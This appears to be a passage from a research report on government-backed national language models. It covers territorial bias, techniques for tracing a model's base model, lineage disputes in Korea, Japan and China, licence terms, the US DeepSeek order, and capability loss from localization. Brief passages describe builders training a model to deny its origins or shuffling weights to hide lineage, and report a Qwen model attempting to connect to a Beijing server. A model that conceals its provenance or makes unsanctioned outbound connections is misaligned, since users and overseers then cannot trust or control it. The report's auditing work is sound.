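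Both local models are small and old, and their developers may never have tried to match a government's position. Rakuten AI 3.0, a newer Japanese model that Rakuten released in March 2026, would be a more direct test. 磯野 and 熊谷 (2026), in *日本とASEAN・グローバルサウスが構築すべき非覇権型AI協力の枠組み*, cite reports that it may use a Chinese open-weight model. If so, its base model comes from China, which disputes Japan's claim to the Senkakus.

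### Why more local text may not help

A national corpus can contain millions of pages about a country but very few that state its territorial claims. A Philippine newspaper is more likely to report a collision between two ships near the Spratlys than to explain the Philippine claim to the islands. Continued pretraining on such articles would teach the model about the collision but might not change its answer about who owns the islands. One Japanese derivative of Qwen still called Taiwan an inseparable part of China after continued pretraining on Japanese text.

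The rival's supporters may also write more. Ko points out that China has about 60 times Taiwan's population and controls the largest Chinese-language platforms. Taiwan's copyright law carries criminal penalties, which may discourage developers from training on Taiwanese text. Even pages with no political purpose can repeat a claim. The international standard for country codes lists Taiwan as a province of China, and airline and hotel websites copy that listing. These explanations are plausible, but Ko didn't count how often each description appears in any training collection.

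Preference datasets rarely cover territorial claims or foreign policy. Guo and colleagues left contentious subjects out of CARE, and Agarwal and colleagues built PLURAL from questions about how people should live. Safety datasets may cover disputes, but they often teach the model to refuse, so a model that used to repeat a rival country's claim would then give no answer.

### Ways to correct the answer

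A ministry could train the model on a small set of targeted examples. Naseh and colleagues needed only ten censored answers to change most of a Qwen model's replies about Taiwan, and the same method should work for a different position. Side effects are a concern because the censorship spread to other Chinese subjects when they used more examples. The ministry would need examples in every language it serves. It would also need to include ordinary questions about the same place, so that the model doesn't recite a territorial claim when someone asks about ferries.

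Retrieval can supply the exact official wording, and staff can update the documents when policy changes. But the search may retrieve the wrong government's documents. In October 2025, the AI search of Naver, South Korea's largest portal, listed Dokdo as Japanese territory for the query "Japanese territory" and cited Japan's foreign ministry, according to Financial News' *Naver AI Labels Dokdo as Japanese Territory* (2025). The source was official and relevant, but the AI search presented Japan's claim as fact. Limiting the collection to Korean documents would probably have prevented this error.

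Li and colleagues suggest, but did not test, retrieving documents across languages so that the model gets the same evidence whichever language the user writes in. This could make answers more consistent, but it would also put rival claims in the prompt, and the model would need to attribute each one to the party making it.

A third approach is to teach the model to present both claims. Japan's National Institute of Informatics is doing this in an extension of AnswerCarefully, its safety dataset for Japanese models (鈴木, 高橋 and Su Myat Noe, *AnswerCarefullyデータセットの拡張*, 2026). The extension will have about 400 questions on regional sensitivities, including the Senkakus, Takeshima, the islands disputed with Russia, and customs such as eating whale meat. The earlier version's 1,800 examples were largely questions that a model should refuse.

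A good answer to the new questions gives several views with brief reasons, and includes the Japanese government's position where one exists. Refusing to answer is wrong, and presenting only one side counts as a safety violation, even if that side is Japan's. 鈴木 and colleagues took the idea from a Chinese dataset whose matching category deals specifically with the Chinese government's official views.

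Such answers are expensive to write because they are long and require expert knowledge, so the team wrote its sample answers mainly as a scoring guide and doesn't consider them full training material. Its evaluation is at an early stage. People have rated only 40 answers, and AI judges have proved poor at spotting factual errors.

Presenting both claims is the most defensible choice for a public chatbot. "Japan claims the islets and South Korea controls them" is true in Japanese, Korean and English, so the model can give the same answer in all three. A government can still have the chatbot state the national position first and in full. Some governments will reject any answer that mentions the rival's claim, and they can use targeted examples to train the model not to mention it, but the chatbot will then misinform citizens about what the other side believes.

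The choice also affects testing. A two-sided answer could fail under Ko's rules, while Kim and Kim put balanced answers in the same category as refusals and irrelevant replies. A ministry that wants both claims presented would need to label balanced answers separately, or it could mistake a chatbot that avoids every question for one that answers fairly.

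## Finding out which model a national model was built on

When Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026, it said it had started from a model in the open-source community but didn't say which one. Many builders leave this out, as the gaps in CNAS's index show. An auditor or government buyer then has to examine the model and its files to work out its lineage, which is the chain of models its weights descend from. The available evidence ranges from nearly worthless to close to conclusive.

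### Asking the chatbot who made it

The easiest test is to ask the chatbot which model it is. If a chatbot presented as Kazakh answers that it is Qwen, it may have been built on Alibaba's instruct checkpoint and kept that answer. But it could also have learned the answer from training examples generated by Qwen, or from conversations with Qwen that people posted online.

Models often name the wrong developer when asked who made them. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of the 41 models tested (27%) named a company that hadn't developed them. Five of the 11 named OpenAI, four named Anthropic and four named DeepSeek, with some naming different companies for different prompts. Anthropic doesn't release its models' weights, so the four models that named it almost certainly did so because of their training text. *STEMMA* (2026) found that most false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

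When a model names the wrong developer, the error can be a trace of the model it was built on. UI-TARS, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, named Alibaba Cloud as its developer, and ByteDance has built versions of UI-TARS on Alibaba's Qwen. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes models that make other mistakes, sending users to another company's documentation or claiming another model's abilities. An auditor could treat any of these errors as a reason to look further.

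Getting the right name from a model also proves little, because builders can train a model to give it. Abbas and colleagues explain that the Fanar team wrote adversarial examples in which a user tries to change the model's stated identity or "training provenance", and trained Fanar to keep to its policy. This is a sensible precaution, since a user could otherwise make Qatar's official chatbot claim any identity. But a builder who wanted to hide a model's origins could use the same training to make it deny them consistently.

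A national model can pick up phrases from a model other than the one it was built on. Fanar was built on Google's Gemma, but three Qwen models generated the Arabic reasoning examples in its chat training. If Fanar ever called itself Qwen, those examples would be a more likely cause than the Gemma weights.

Câmara proposes an eight-test audit for buyers who can't see a model's weights, starting with provenance. The buyer asks for the base family, the licence and the training data's cutoff date, then checks the answers against public configuration files and licence terms.

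### Files that come with the weights

A downloadable model is a folder containing the weights and, normally, a configuration file, a tokenizer and a licence. The configuration file lists the number of layers, their width and the model type, which determines what code the software runs.

These details can reveal the base model within hours. On 2 September 2026 HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, released HUMAIN M3 as a "100% Saudi Model". Readers soon noticed that it had 428 billion weights, 23 billion of them active for each token, exactly like MiniMax M3, a recent Chinese model. Sultan Alfaifi, who had announced HUMAIN M3, then confirmed that HUMAIN had built it on MiniMax M3, according to Huxiu's *中国开源大模型成全球AI底座，多国‘套壳’现象凸显* (2026).

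Without that admission, the matching configuration files would have shown only that the two models share an architecture. A developer can copy another model's architecture and train its own weights, as 01.AI did with Llama, and the configuration file would look much the same.

The tokenizer is slightly better evidence, because most derivatives keep their base model's tokenizer. But a developer training from scratch may borrow a good tokenizer from another model, and a determined developer can replace the base model's tokenizer, so neither a match nor a difference is conclusive.

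A licence file or copyright notice can be close to a confession, although it may cover only borrowed code. Anyone can also delete it.

### Comparing the answers of two models

If a national model's weights aren't public, outsiders can compare its answers with those of the suspected base model. Two good models will agree on many prompts even if they are unrelated, so outsiders must decide how much agreement is suspicious. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compares how often the suspect model agrees with the base to how often control models, known to be unrelated to the base, agree with it.

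Suppose that a ministry's chatbot and Qwen give the same output on a share $\mu$ of $n$ prompts, and that the chatbot and control model $i$ agree on a share $\mu_i$. A z-test asks whether the difference is too large to be chance:

$$z = \frac{\mu - \mu_i}{\sqrt{2\bar\mu(1-\bar\mu)/n}}$$

Here $\bar\mu$ is the average of the two shares. With 1,000 prompts, agreement of 60% with Qwen and 50% with the control gives $z \approx 4.5$, which would almost never happen by chance. Agreement with Qwen must be significantly higher than agreement with each control model, and the test corrects for the number of comparisons.

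The result depends heavily on the controls. For a French model that writes Python code, the paper recommends other French models, other coding models or, ideally, other French coding models. An auditor who tested an Arabic chatbot against controls with poor Arabic could find a significant similarity to almost any model that is good at Arabic. Training on another model's answers is a worse problem, because a model trained from scratch on text written by Qwen may agree with Qwen unusually often without sharing any of its weights.

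*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses a trace that is harder to pick up by accident. A model tends to remember text from late in its training better than text from early on. If a suspect model also remembers the base model's later training documents better than its earlier ones, it probably descends from the base model. The method gives exact error rates, but it requires the base model's training documents in order, which Alibaba, Google and Meta keep private. Each company could test other people's models itself, and the paper suggests disclosing only part of the order, such as that of the Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders can check the result. The tests also require either a great deal of text from the suspect model or the retraining of several models.

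### Comparing weights

When both models are downloadable, an auditor can give them the same text and compare their internal activity. However, models trained on similar text can develop similar activity, so comparing their weights is usually more informative.

The usual measure is cosine similarity. For two lists of weights $a$ and $b$ of the same length, it is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

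The cosine is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Most weights in a language model are scattered around zero, with about as many positive as negative, so for unrelated models the products in the numerator mostly cancel out. This leaves a cosine of roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ or less for lists of $n$ numbers. For 5,120 numbers, that is about 0.014, so a cosine of 0.9 would be overwhelming evidence of a shared origin.

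Normalization layers are the exception. They rescale the numbers that pass through a model, and their weights normally start at 1 and stay near it. Take two invented lists of four:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Model B | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The products add up to 4.00 and each list's squares add up to 4.04, so the cosine is $4.00/4.04 \approx 0.99$. Yet knowing that a weight in model A is above 1 doesn't help predict whether the matching weight in model B is too. The cosine is high only because all eight weights are near 1.

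Pearson's correlation avoids this by subtracting each list's average before calculating the cosine. Model A becomes 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and model B becomes 0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1. The products of the paired numbers add up to 0, so the correlation is 0. In general, if the spread of each list is a fraction $c$ of its average, two unrelated lists have a cosine of about $1/(1+c^2)$ without this subtraction, which is again 0.99 when the spread is one-tenth of the average.

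### A test with a known error rate

A high similarity between two models is hard to interpret without knowing how often unrelated models are that similar. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) solved this problem using a fact about how models store what they learn.

Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, small components that respond to patterns in the text. Their order is arbitrary, because swapping any two units along with their connections leaves every answer unchanged. Two models trained from separate random starting weights would therefore have similar units in the same positions only by chance, while a model built on another keeps the original's order.

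The researchers pair each unit in one model with its most similar counterpart in the other, then check whether the pairs line up. If unit $i$ is paired with unit $\pi(i)$, the Spearman correlation between the two orders is

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\pi(i)-i)^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If five units are paired in order, $r$ is 1. If units 1 to 5 are instead paired with units 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4, the squared differences add up to 14 and $r$ is 0.3, which could easily be luck with so few units. With 10,000 units, $r$ is rarely more than about 0.02 from zero by chance, so even a faint alignment is strong evidence.

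The test converts $r$ into a p-value, the probability that two unrelated models would match at least this closely. If an auditor accuses only pairs with a p-value below 0.001, the auditor will wrongly accuse one unrelated pair in a thousand. This holds whatever text the models were trained on, so two Korean models won't look related just because they learned from the same newspapers.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and all 69 had extremely small p-values. One of the related models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, more than four times as many as in Fanar's continued pretraining. The kind of adaptation that governments do is therefore unlikely to stop this test from identifying the base model.

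A builder could try to hide which model they started from by shuffling the hidden units after training. The researchers designed another test that uses the models' internal activity to match up the units before comparing them. Its scores aren't exact p-values, but across the 141 independent pairs they were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as real p-values would be, while every related pair scored close to zero. A threshold of 0.05 would wrongly flag about seven of the 141 as related, and a stricter one would flag fewer. The test also works across different architectures and can find a single borrowed part. For example, it identified which layers Meta had taken from Llama 3.1 8B to make the smaller Llama 3.2 models.

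Later work supports the idea that the random starting weights leave a lasting trace in a model. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) further trained related and unrelated models on the same new text, either children's stories or computer code. Older fingerprinting methods mostly tracked how similar the training text was, while a fingerprint based on the starting weights correctly identified the descendants in both cases.

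A fingerprint also has to survive the changes that builders make before release. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tests its method on models compressed to 8 and 4 bits, models with up to half of their weights removed, and models fine-tuned on four public datasets. These tests are fair for a hobbyist's derivative but lenient for a national model. One of the fine-tuning runs used 38,400 examples, about a hundredth of the number used to fine-tune Fanar.

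Even a perfect test for comparing models' weights has two limits. Zhu and colleagues count a model as independent if it was trained from random weights on another model's answers, so a national model trained on Qwen's answers can pass the test and still reproduce the opinions in them. The test also requires both models' weights, which outsiders may not have. Kazakhstan's AlemLLM can be downloaded, but its most likely base, Yi-Lightning, can't, so only Yi-Lightning's developer, 01.AI, could compare the two.

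### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

Disputes about which model another was built on usually begin with much weaker evidence. In 2025, Yoon, Chun and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, accused the Chinese company Huawei of making a Pangu model by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

The researchers measured the spread of the weights in each layer's attention component, which determines which earlier words a model draws on. This gave them a few numbers per layer, which they plotted from the first layer to the last to get a set of curves for each model. They then correlated the curves of twelve models. Most pairs had a correlation between 0.3 and 0.7, but the pair of Pangu and Qwen was a clear outlier.

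They also checked models known to be related. An Nvidia model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 70B had virtually the same curves as Llama. The most relevant check was a Qwen model that Alibaba had converted from an ordinary architecture to a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Pangu would have needed a similar conversion. The Qwen model's curves remained very similar after the conversion.

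Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which develops Pangu, denied in July 2025 that it had trained the model starting from another company's model. It acknowledged using some open-source code and said it had followed the licences.

The curves are good grounds for suspicion but don't prove the accusation. The checks show that related models have similar curves, but they don't rule out similar curves in unrelated models, and most of the twelve models already had fairly similar ones. Twelve models make only 66 pairs, too few to reveal a coincidence that happens once in a few hundred pairs. The method also reduces millions of weights to one measure of spread, which could depend on the training recipe as well as the ancestry. The researchers had Pangu's weights, so they could have matched hidden units, which would have been a much better test.

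### Upstage's Solar and Zhipu's GLM

A comparison of weights can go badly wrong, as one did in South Korea. On 30 December 2025 the startup Upstage released Solar Open 100B, its entry in a government programme to build AI models independently. Within two days Ko Suk-hyun, head of another Korean startup, Sionic AI, publicly claimed that the model was a fine-tuned copy of GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Zhipu.

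Ko's main evidence was a cosine similarity of 0.989 between the models' normalization layers. He expected about 0.38 for independent models. According to Donga.com's *위기에 더욱 빛난 ‘업스테이지’, 표절 의혹의 전말과 시사점에 대하여* (2026), Reddit users had also found what looked like renamed GLM code, including a trace of a removed GLM component.

As the invented example shows, a value of 0.989 is normal for unrelated normalization layers if the spread of their values is about a tenth of the average. Others soon confirmed this with real models. Park's *“국가대표 AI 업스테이지 중국 표절” 주장…업스테이지 대표 “전 과정 공개” 반박* reports that someone applied Ko's method to Phi, an unrelated Microsoft model, and found it more than 90% similar to GLM. Kyunghyun Cho, a computer scientist at New York University, suggested using Pearson's correlation instead. By that measure, the similarity between Solar and GLM fell to nearly zero.

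Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, answered the other claims at a public session on 2 January 2026. One was that Upstage had taken GLM's tokenizer, with about 151,000 tokens, and added 45,000 to get Solar's 196,000. Kim replied that the two tokenizers share only about 80,000 tokens, or 41% of Solar's, whereas models in the same family usually share 70% or more, according to ZDNet Korea's *“솔라 독창성, 99.99%”…업스테이지, 데이터 공개로 도용 의혹 반박*. If Upstage had extended GLM's tokenizer, Solar's would contain all 151,000 of GLM's tokens, which would make up 77% of it. The figures therefore rule out that claim, but they don't rule out that Upstage started from a GLM model and replaced its tokenizer.

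Kim also showed training logs. A model with random weights spreads its predictions almost evenly over its vocabulary, so its error, as measured by the pretraining formula, starts near $\ln 196{,}000 \approx 12.2$ per token. The error of a model already trained on GLM's languages starts much lower, or drops very quickly if the tokenizer is new. A complete log that shows the error falling slowly from a high start is therefore good evidence of training from scratch, if it is genuine. Saved checkpoints are better evidence because outsiders can run weight tests on them.

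One of Kim's arguments was weak. He pointed out that the disputed layers make up about 0.0004% of Solar, and presented the rest as entirely different from other models. But in a model of this size, that small share is still nearly 400,000 numbers. If they had matched for any reason other than a common starting value, that would have been strong evidence of copying.

Ko later withdrew the accusation and apologised, according to KBS World's *Naver Defends Move to Use Chinese Open Source in Multimodal AI Model*. Upstage did use a standard architecture and some openly licensed code for running the model. It counts a model as built from scratch if the developer starts with random weights and trains them itself. That is the right definition for a question about inherited values, because the code that runs a model does not pass on any values.

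### Rakuten AI 3.0 and DeepSeek

The model that Rakuten built on could be identified without statistics. Rakuten released its own model, which has about 700 billion weights, under an Apache 2.0 licence on 17 March 2026. The release was part of GENIAC, a government project to strengthen Japan's ability to develop generative AI. GENIAC paid for part of the computing, according to Mynavi News' *楽天、GENIACプロジェクトの一環として開発されたAIモデル「Rakuten AI 3.0」提供開始* (2026).

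Japanese users suspected a Chinese base on the first day, after asking the model about history and territory. It gave Japan's position on the Senkaku Islands but also mentioned China's claim, and it listed crimes by the Japanese army, including those of Unit 731, which experimented on prisoners. These answers are poor evidence of a Chinese base, because Unit 731's crimes are historical fact and Japan's National Institute of Informatics wants models to present both sides of the Senkaku dispute.

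Users then opened the configuration file, which listed DeepSeek V3 as the model type. The folder had no DeepSeek licence. After complaints, Rakuten added a file with the line "Copyright (c) 2023 DeepSeek", according to World Journal's *日最強「國產大模型」被扒全是中國代碼* (2026), which relays Chinese media. Rakuten hadn't responded publicly at the time of that report.

Rakuten's model was almost certainly built on DeepSeek V3. Rakuten had said that it built on an existing open model, its model is about the same size as DeepSeek's, and it credited DeepSeek when challenged. The configuration file and copyright notice would not be proof on their own, because a configuration file can reflect a borrowed architecture and a copyright notice can cover only code. A comparison of the weights could confirm the base model.

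DeepSeek's licence allows companies to modify and sell the model, so adapting it was legal, but they must keep the copyright notice, which Rakuten at first left out. A ministry choosing a Japanese model for a school history course would want to test a DeepSeek derivative for inherited censorship, but it couldn't have known to do so from Rakuten's announcement, which concealed the model's origin.

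### What governments require of a national model

Rakuten's use of a foreign base model would have disqualified it from South Korea's programme, which is spending more than 200 billion won (about $150 million) on models that teams are supposed to train from scratch. This standard is far stricter than the one Korean developers follow elsewhere. The Korea Times reported that nearly half of the derivative models they published in the first eight months of 2026 were built on Chinese models.

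Naver Cloud, part of Korea's largest internet portal, was eliminated in January 2026 because its entry, HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, used the vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, including its weights. A vision encoder turns a picture into numbers that the language model can process. Naver replied that using proven encoders is standard practice and that it had disclosed the choice in a technical report. It also argued that the encoder was replaceable and not a core part of the model, according to ZDNet Korea's *네이버, 중국 AI 모델 걷어낸다…독자 비전 인코더 개발*.

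Naver was right that the part was replaceable, since it finished its own encoder in early March. The old encoder may have missed some Korean cultural detail. Foreign encoders typically identify a *harubang*, the carved stone guardian of Jeju Island, only as a statue, while Naver trained its own on Korean from the start so that the image leads directly to the Korean word. But an encoder has little influence on what a chatbot tells citizens about politics or family life, so the decision makes more sense as a rule about technological dependence than about values.

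Upstage, LG AI Research and SK Telecom advanced to the next stage of the South Korean programme in August, according to Republic World's *Chinese AI Technology Powers Nearly Half Of South Korea's New AI Models*. Huxiu wrote in September that at least three of the five original finalists had used Chinese models. That description can mislead because it could cover anything from a file of code to a complete set of weights.

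Japan allows much more. Ito and Takaguchi found that some derivatives of Qwen and DeepSeek counted as "domestic base models" in government-backed projects, and GENIAC supported Rakuten. Supporting such models is defensible if the aim is to train engineers and get a useful Japanese model quickly, because adapting a model with 700 billion weights takes skill. Calling them "domestic" is less defensible, because an official who reads that label may reasonably assume that no Chinese developer decided how the model should discuss Taiwan.

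A rule against foreign weights also doesn't cover answers from foreign models in the training data. A government concerned about values would need to ask for a list of the models that wrote or graded the data, like the one the Fanar team published.

### When a licence requires the name

Some licences require a derivative model's name to include the base model's name. Câmara notes that under clause 1.b.i of the Llama 3.1 licence, the name of any derivative that a builder distributes must begin with "Llama". A government may dislike this because its flagship model's name would advertise an American company in news coverage, but it is the simplest way available to tell users what the model was built on.

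Permissive licences, such as the MIT licence on DeepSeek's models, require only that the copyright notice stay with the files. Few citizens will open those files, and people who use the chatbot through a website won't receive them.

Chinese developers have started to attach more conditions to their models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 under a custom licence that imposes a branding requirement on companies with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. Companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year need a separate agreement with Moonshot before they use Kimi K3 or a derivative commercially. A national telecom company hosting an adapted Kimi for other businesses could easily exceed that limit. It would then need a Chinese supplier's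 consent, even though the weights were on its own machines.

### The American order against DeepSeek

A model's lineage can also determine whether a government may use a product. On 19 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security made public an order, signed on 24 July, that removes DeepSeek's products from the computer systems of civilian federal agencies. It extends to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order doesn't cover national security systems, which fall under separate authorities, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026).

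Many federal contractors must now make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors supplied or used DeepSeek products in a government contract, and report anything they find within three business days, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). A contractor that had adopted Rakuten AI 3.0 based on its announcement could have been using DeepSeek's weights without knowing it.

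Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, say it isn't clear how the order's phrase "developed using" applies to fine-tuned models or to models trained on DeepSeek's outputs, and give Nvidia's Nemotron models as an example. A retrained DeepSeek model fits the wording naturally because it still contains DeepSeek's weights. Models without those weights are harder to classify. For example, the Fanar team used DeepSeek's R1 only to sort mathematics and reasoning prompts into 61 categories. On the broadest reading, even that might count as developing Fanar with DeepSeek, and no test of Fanar's weights would reveal it.

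Three of the reasons Homeland Security gives for the order do not apply to a derivative that runs on an agency's own machines: DeepSeek's servers in China, the personal data it collects when people open accounts, and flaws in its iPhone app. A fourth, that the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, could apply. Cohere, the Canadian company that found a Qwen model attempting to connect to a server in Beijing, has asked governments to clarify whether their limits on Chinese AI cover models running on government computers, according to The Indian Express.

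Agencies can apply for an exception if, for example, removing a product would disrupt an essential function. They had 60 days from the signing to apply, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), so the deadline was in September, about four weeks before the order became public. An agency that discovers only now that a supplier built on DeepSeek appears to have missed the deadline, unless the department extends it. The department will review the order within a year of signing and annually after that.

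## What heavy localization costs in capability

Suppose a ministry trains its chatbot until it gives local answers about family duties and a disputed border, then finds that it is worse at mathematics than the chatbot the foreign maker gives away. Two losses could explain the difference.

Forgetting happens when training damages abilities the downloaded weights already had. Forgoing happens when the ministry starts from the pretrained checkpoint, which lacks the maker's post-training, and does worse post-training of its own. The ministry can check for forgetting by comparing its finished model with the checkpoint it started from. If the finished model performs worse only than the maker's instruct checkpoint, that suggests forgoing. Gentler training reduces forgetting, but the ministry can make up for forgoing only by improving its post-training.

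### How a model forgets

A model uses the same weights to write Hungarian, do algebra and express opinions. Training it on a Hungarian newspaper adjusts those weights to predict the newspaper's text better, regardless of the effect on algebra. If the training changes weights that matter for both, the model can get worse at algebra, and further training may never repair the damage unless the training text includes some algebra.

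*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) reports that Llama 2 7B's performance fell to nearly zero within the first few steps of training on Basque without any English. The paper suggests that the sudden change of language destroyed the model's ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. Including English text prevented the collapse. Models that predicted text about equally well could still differ greatly on tasks, so a developer who tracked only training error might miss the damage.

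Fine-tuning weakens some abilities more than others. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on chemistry, tool use and law, then tested nine kinds of ability the model already had. Most of the loss was in tasks where the model writes its own answer: code, mathematics, following instructions, refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training). Scores on tests with fixed answer options, such as the general knowledge test MMLU, stayed comparatively stable.

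Three Hungarian adaptations show how large the losses can be. Osváth, Molnár and colleagues (2026), in *Made in Hungary*, compared each with the instruct checkpoint it started from:

| Test | Qwen3 4B → Racka | Llama 3.1 8B → ChatPULI | Qwen 2.5 7B → PULI Trio-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 82.9 → 59.7 | 68.5 → 65.2 | 75.5 → 73.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 94.3 → 67.8 | 75.3 → 46.4 | 88.6 → 82.6 |
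| Exact instructions (IFEval) | 82.3 → 56.7 | 73.9 → 48.4 | 71.4 → 53.3 |
| Code (HumanEval) | 92.0 → 29.9 | 57.8 → 12.0 | 71.2 → 37.7 |

All three models were built from finished chatbots, so these losses are in abilities they already had. The two PULI models lost only two or three points on general knowledge, but one lost about half of its coding score and the other about four-fifths.

Racka's makers had reported no loss in Hungarian, with average scores of 45.4 for Racka and 45.3 for Qwen. Most of their tests ranked the answer options by probability, which left the models no room to reason first. When Osváth and colleagues let both models reason, Racka fell 15.8 points behind. (They work at the institute that built the PULI models, so an outside group should repeat the comparison.)

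Some apparent forgetting is easy to reverse. PULI Trio-Q's score on a Hungarian knowledge test fell from 48.5 to 4.7 after continued pretraining, then rose to 59.6 after supervised fine-tuning. The model had probably retained much of its knowledge but no longer reliably answered questions. Racka's developers had not yet fine-tuned it, which may be one reason its losses were so broad.

### Why every brake on forgetting also slows value change

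Let $s$ be the share of a planned change to the weights that a builder actually makes. If the maker had already trained an old ability close to its best, and the change is small, then roughly

$$\text{rise in old error} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,s^2 \qquad\qquad \text{shift in values} \approx v\,s$$

Here $c$ measures how quickly the old ability deteriorates when the weights move in that direction, and $v$ is the shift in values from making the whole change. Making half the change gives half the shift in values but only a quarter of the forgetting. By this reasoning, the second half of a value change causes three times as much forgetting as the first.

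Joshi and colleagues found this kind of trade-off for tool use. A lower learning rate and smaller batches (groups of examples processed together in one step) reduced the new skill by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on earlier abilities. For law, however, the best setting raised the exam score by 23.3 points but lowered scores elsewhere by 9.9, and keeping that drop below 2 points reduced the gain to 7.3. They didn't train on values, so it is unclear which case national values would resemble. They also found that the weights had moved about as far in runs that forgot badly as in runs that didn't, so a builder has to test the abilities themselves.

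A builder can use replay even when the maker keeps the original training text private. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that a model can generate text to replace it, even after chat training. Most of the experiments used tiny models with at most 46 million weights. Text from a foreign chatbot would also contain the chatbot's opinions and refusals, so a ministry that replayed it without filtering would reinforce what it wanted to change.

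Merging limits damage to capability most directly, because it sets how much of each change to the model is kept. Fanar's final merge kept the same share of the cultural training as of any damage.

Training only a small share of a model's parameters protects its existing abilities less than builders may expect. Racka's makers used LoRA, which trains small corrections to the weights, and said it should "inherently aid in overcoming catastrophic forgetting". They trained the equivalent of 12.5% of the parameters, and the model's coding score still fell by two-thirds. Osváth and colleagues point out that the cited study found LoRA caused less forgetting than full training but did not prevent it. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), LoRA training on data about human behaviour significantly lowered school mathematics scores in six of eight models. The score fell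 by 25 points in a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 12 points in one with 14 billion, so larger models may have more room for new material.

A builder can also protect particular layers. Ahuja and Blevins (2026), in *Specializing Without Forgetting*, continued the pretraining of Gemma 3 4B on five language families, then restored some layers to their original weights. Restoring the middle layers recovered the most reading comprehension. Training with the layers they had identified frozen worked even better, and average comprehension ended above the original model's. But if a model's opinions depend on the same layers, freezing those layers would preserve the opinions too.

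### What value training itself costs

Training aimed only at values can take very little data and computing time. Czolgowski and Iyasele retrained the Polish model Bielik on fewer than 1,200 examples, in under 15 minutes on one chip. They report that this reduced its mismatch with survey answers by 16.8%. But some of the error shifted to other groups. The groups Bielik represented worst were American before the retraining and elderly Chinese people afterwards.

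Models seem to keep most of their general abilities after training on survey data. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) used such data to train ten versions of Falcon3 7B, each to express one value less. They averaged 65.85% on MMLU, compared with 68.10% for the original, and 80.26% on mathematics, compared with 80.44%. In *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025), however, Llama 3.1 8B's pretrained checkpoint did worse on MMLU after survey training, and scores varied with the culture it was trained on.

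Nous claims that Arete kept its abilities, but the Falcon result is better evidence that a small amount of localization does little harm to capability. Even so, the Falcon mathematics test accepted any answer with the right final number, so a model could have become worse at following the required format without losing points. MMLU would probably not detect this decline either.

The clearest experiment on how the amount of training affects a model found a different kind of loss. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as one favouring the individual and one favouring the group. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to prefer one side and tested them repeatedly during training.

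Within a small fraction of one pass through the data, the models by default chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including questions about work and family, which the training had left out. As training continued, they also became less able to answer from the other side when told to. By the end, Llama could hardly do this in the multiple-choice test. Reducing the penalty for moving away from the original model made this decline worse.

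The models' failure to follow instructions explains only a small part of this. When Dierking and colleagues asked the trained models which of two answers expressed the opposing view, they usually chose the wrong one. After a little further training on these questions, Llama's ability to answer from either side rose from near zero to over 90%, and it mostly kept its new default view.

The chatbot's advice to the young woman with a job offer abroad, that she win her parents over, might be what her government wants. But if she then asked for help writing the case for deciding alone, a model that had lost the ability to argue that side would be less useful to her. A ministry that serves several religious communities with one model and different system prompts would have the same problem. The experiments were deliberately one-sided, and the models could still argue for the other side in their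 own words for some time after they stopped choosing it in the test. A ministry could therefore get most of the default it wants by stopping training early.

*Aligned but Flattened* (2026) found that training on World Values Survey data brought models' answers closer to local opinion but made them less diverse. Neither project shows how mathematical or coding ability declines as the amount of value training increases. Joshi and colleagues varied the amount of training and tested those abilities, but they were teaching models skills rather than values.

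### Fanar against Google's own chatbot

Fanar-27B and Google's chat version of Gemma 3 27B started from the same pretrained checkpoint, so comparing them shows what Qatar gave up by doing its own post-training. Abbas and colleagues tested both:

| Test | Fanar-27B | Gemma 3 27B, chat |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 93.7 | 95.8 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH500) | 81.0 | 88.6 |
| Competition mathematics (AMC23) | 62.5 | 77.5 |
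| Harder competition mathematics (AIME24) | 23.3 | 40.0 |
| English conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 6.12 | 7.24 |
| Arabic conversation (in-house test) | 9.25 | 9.77 |
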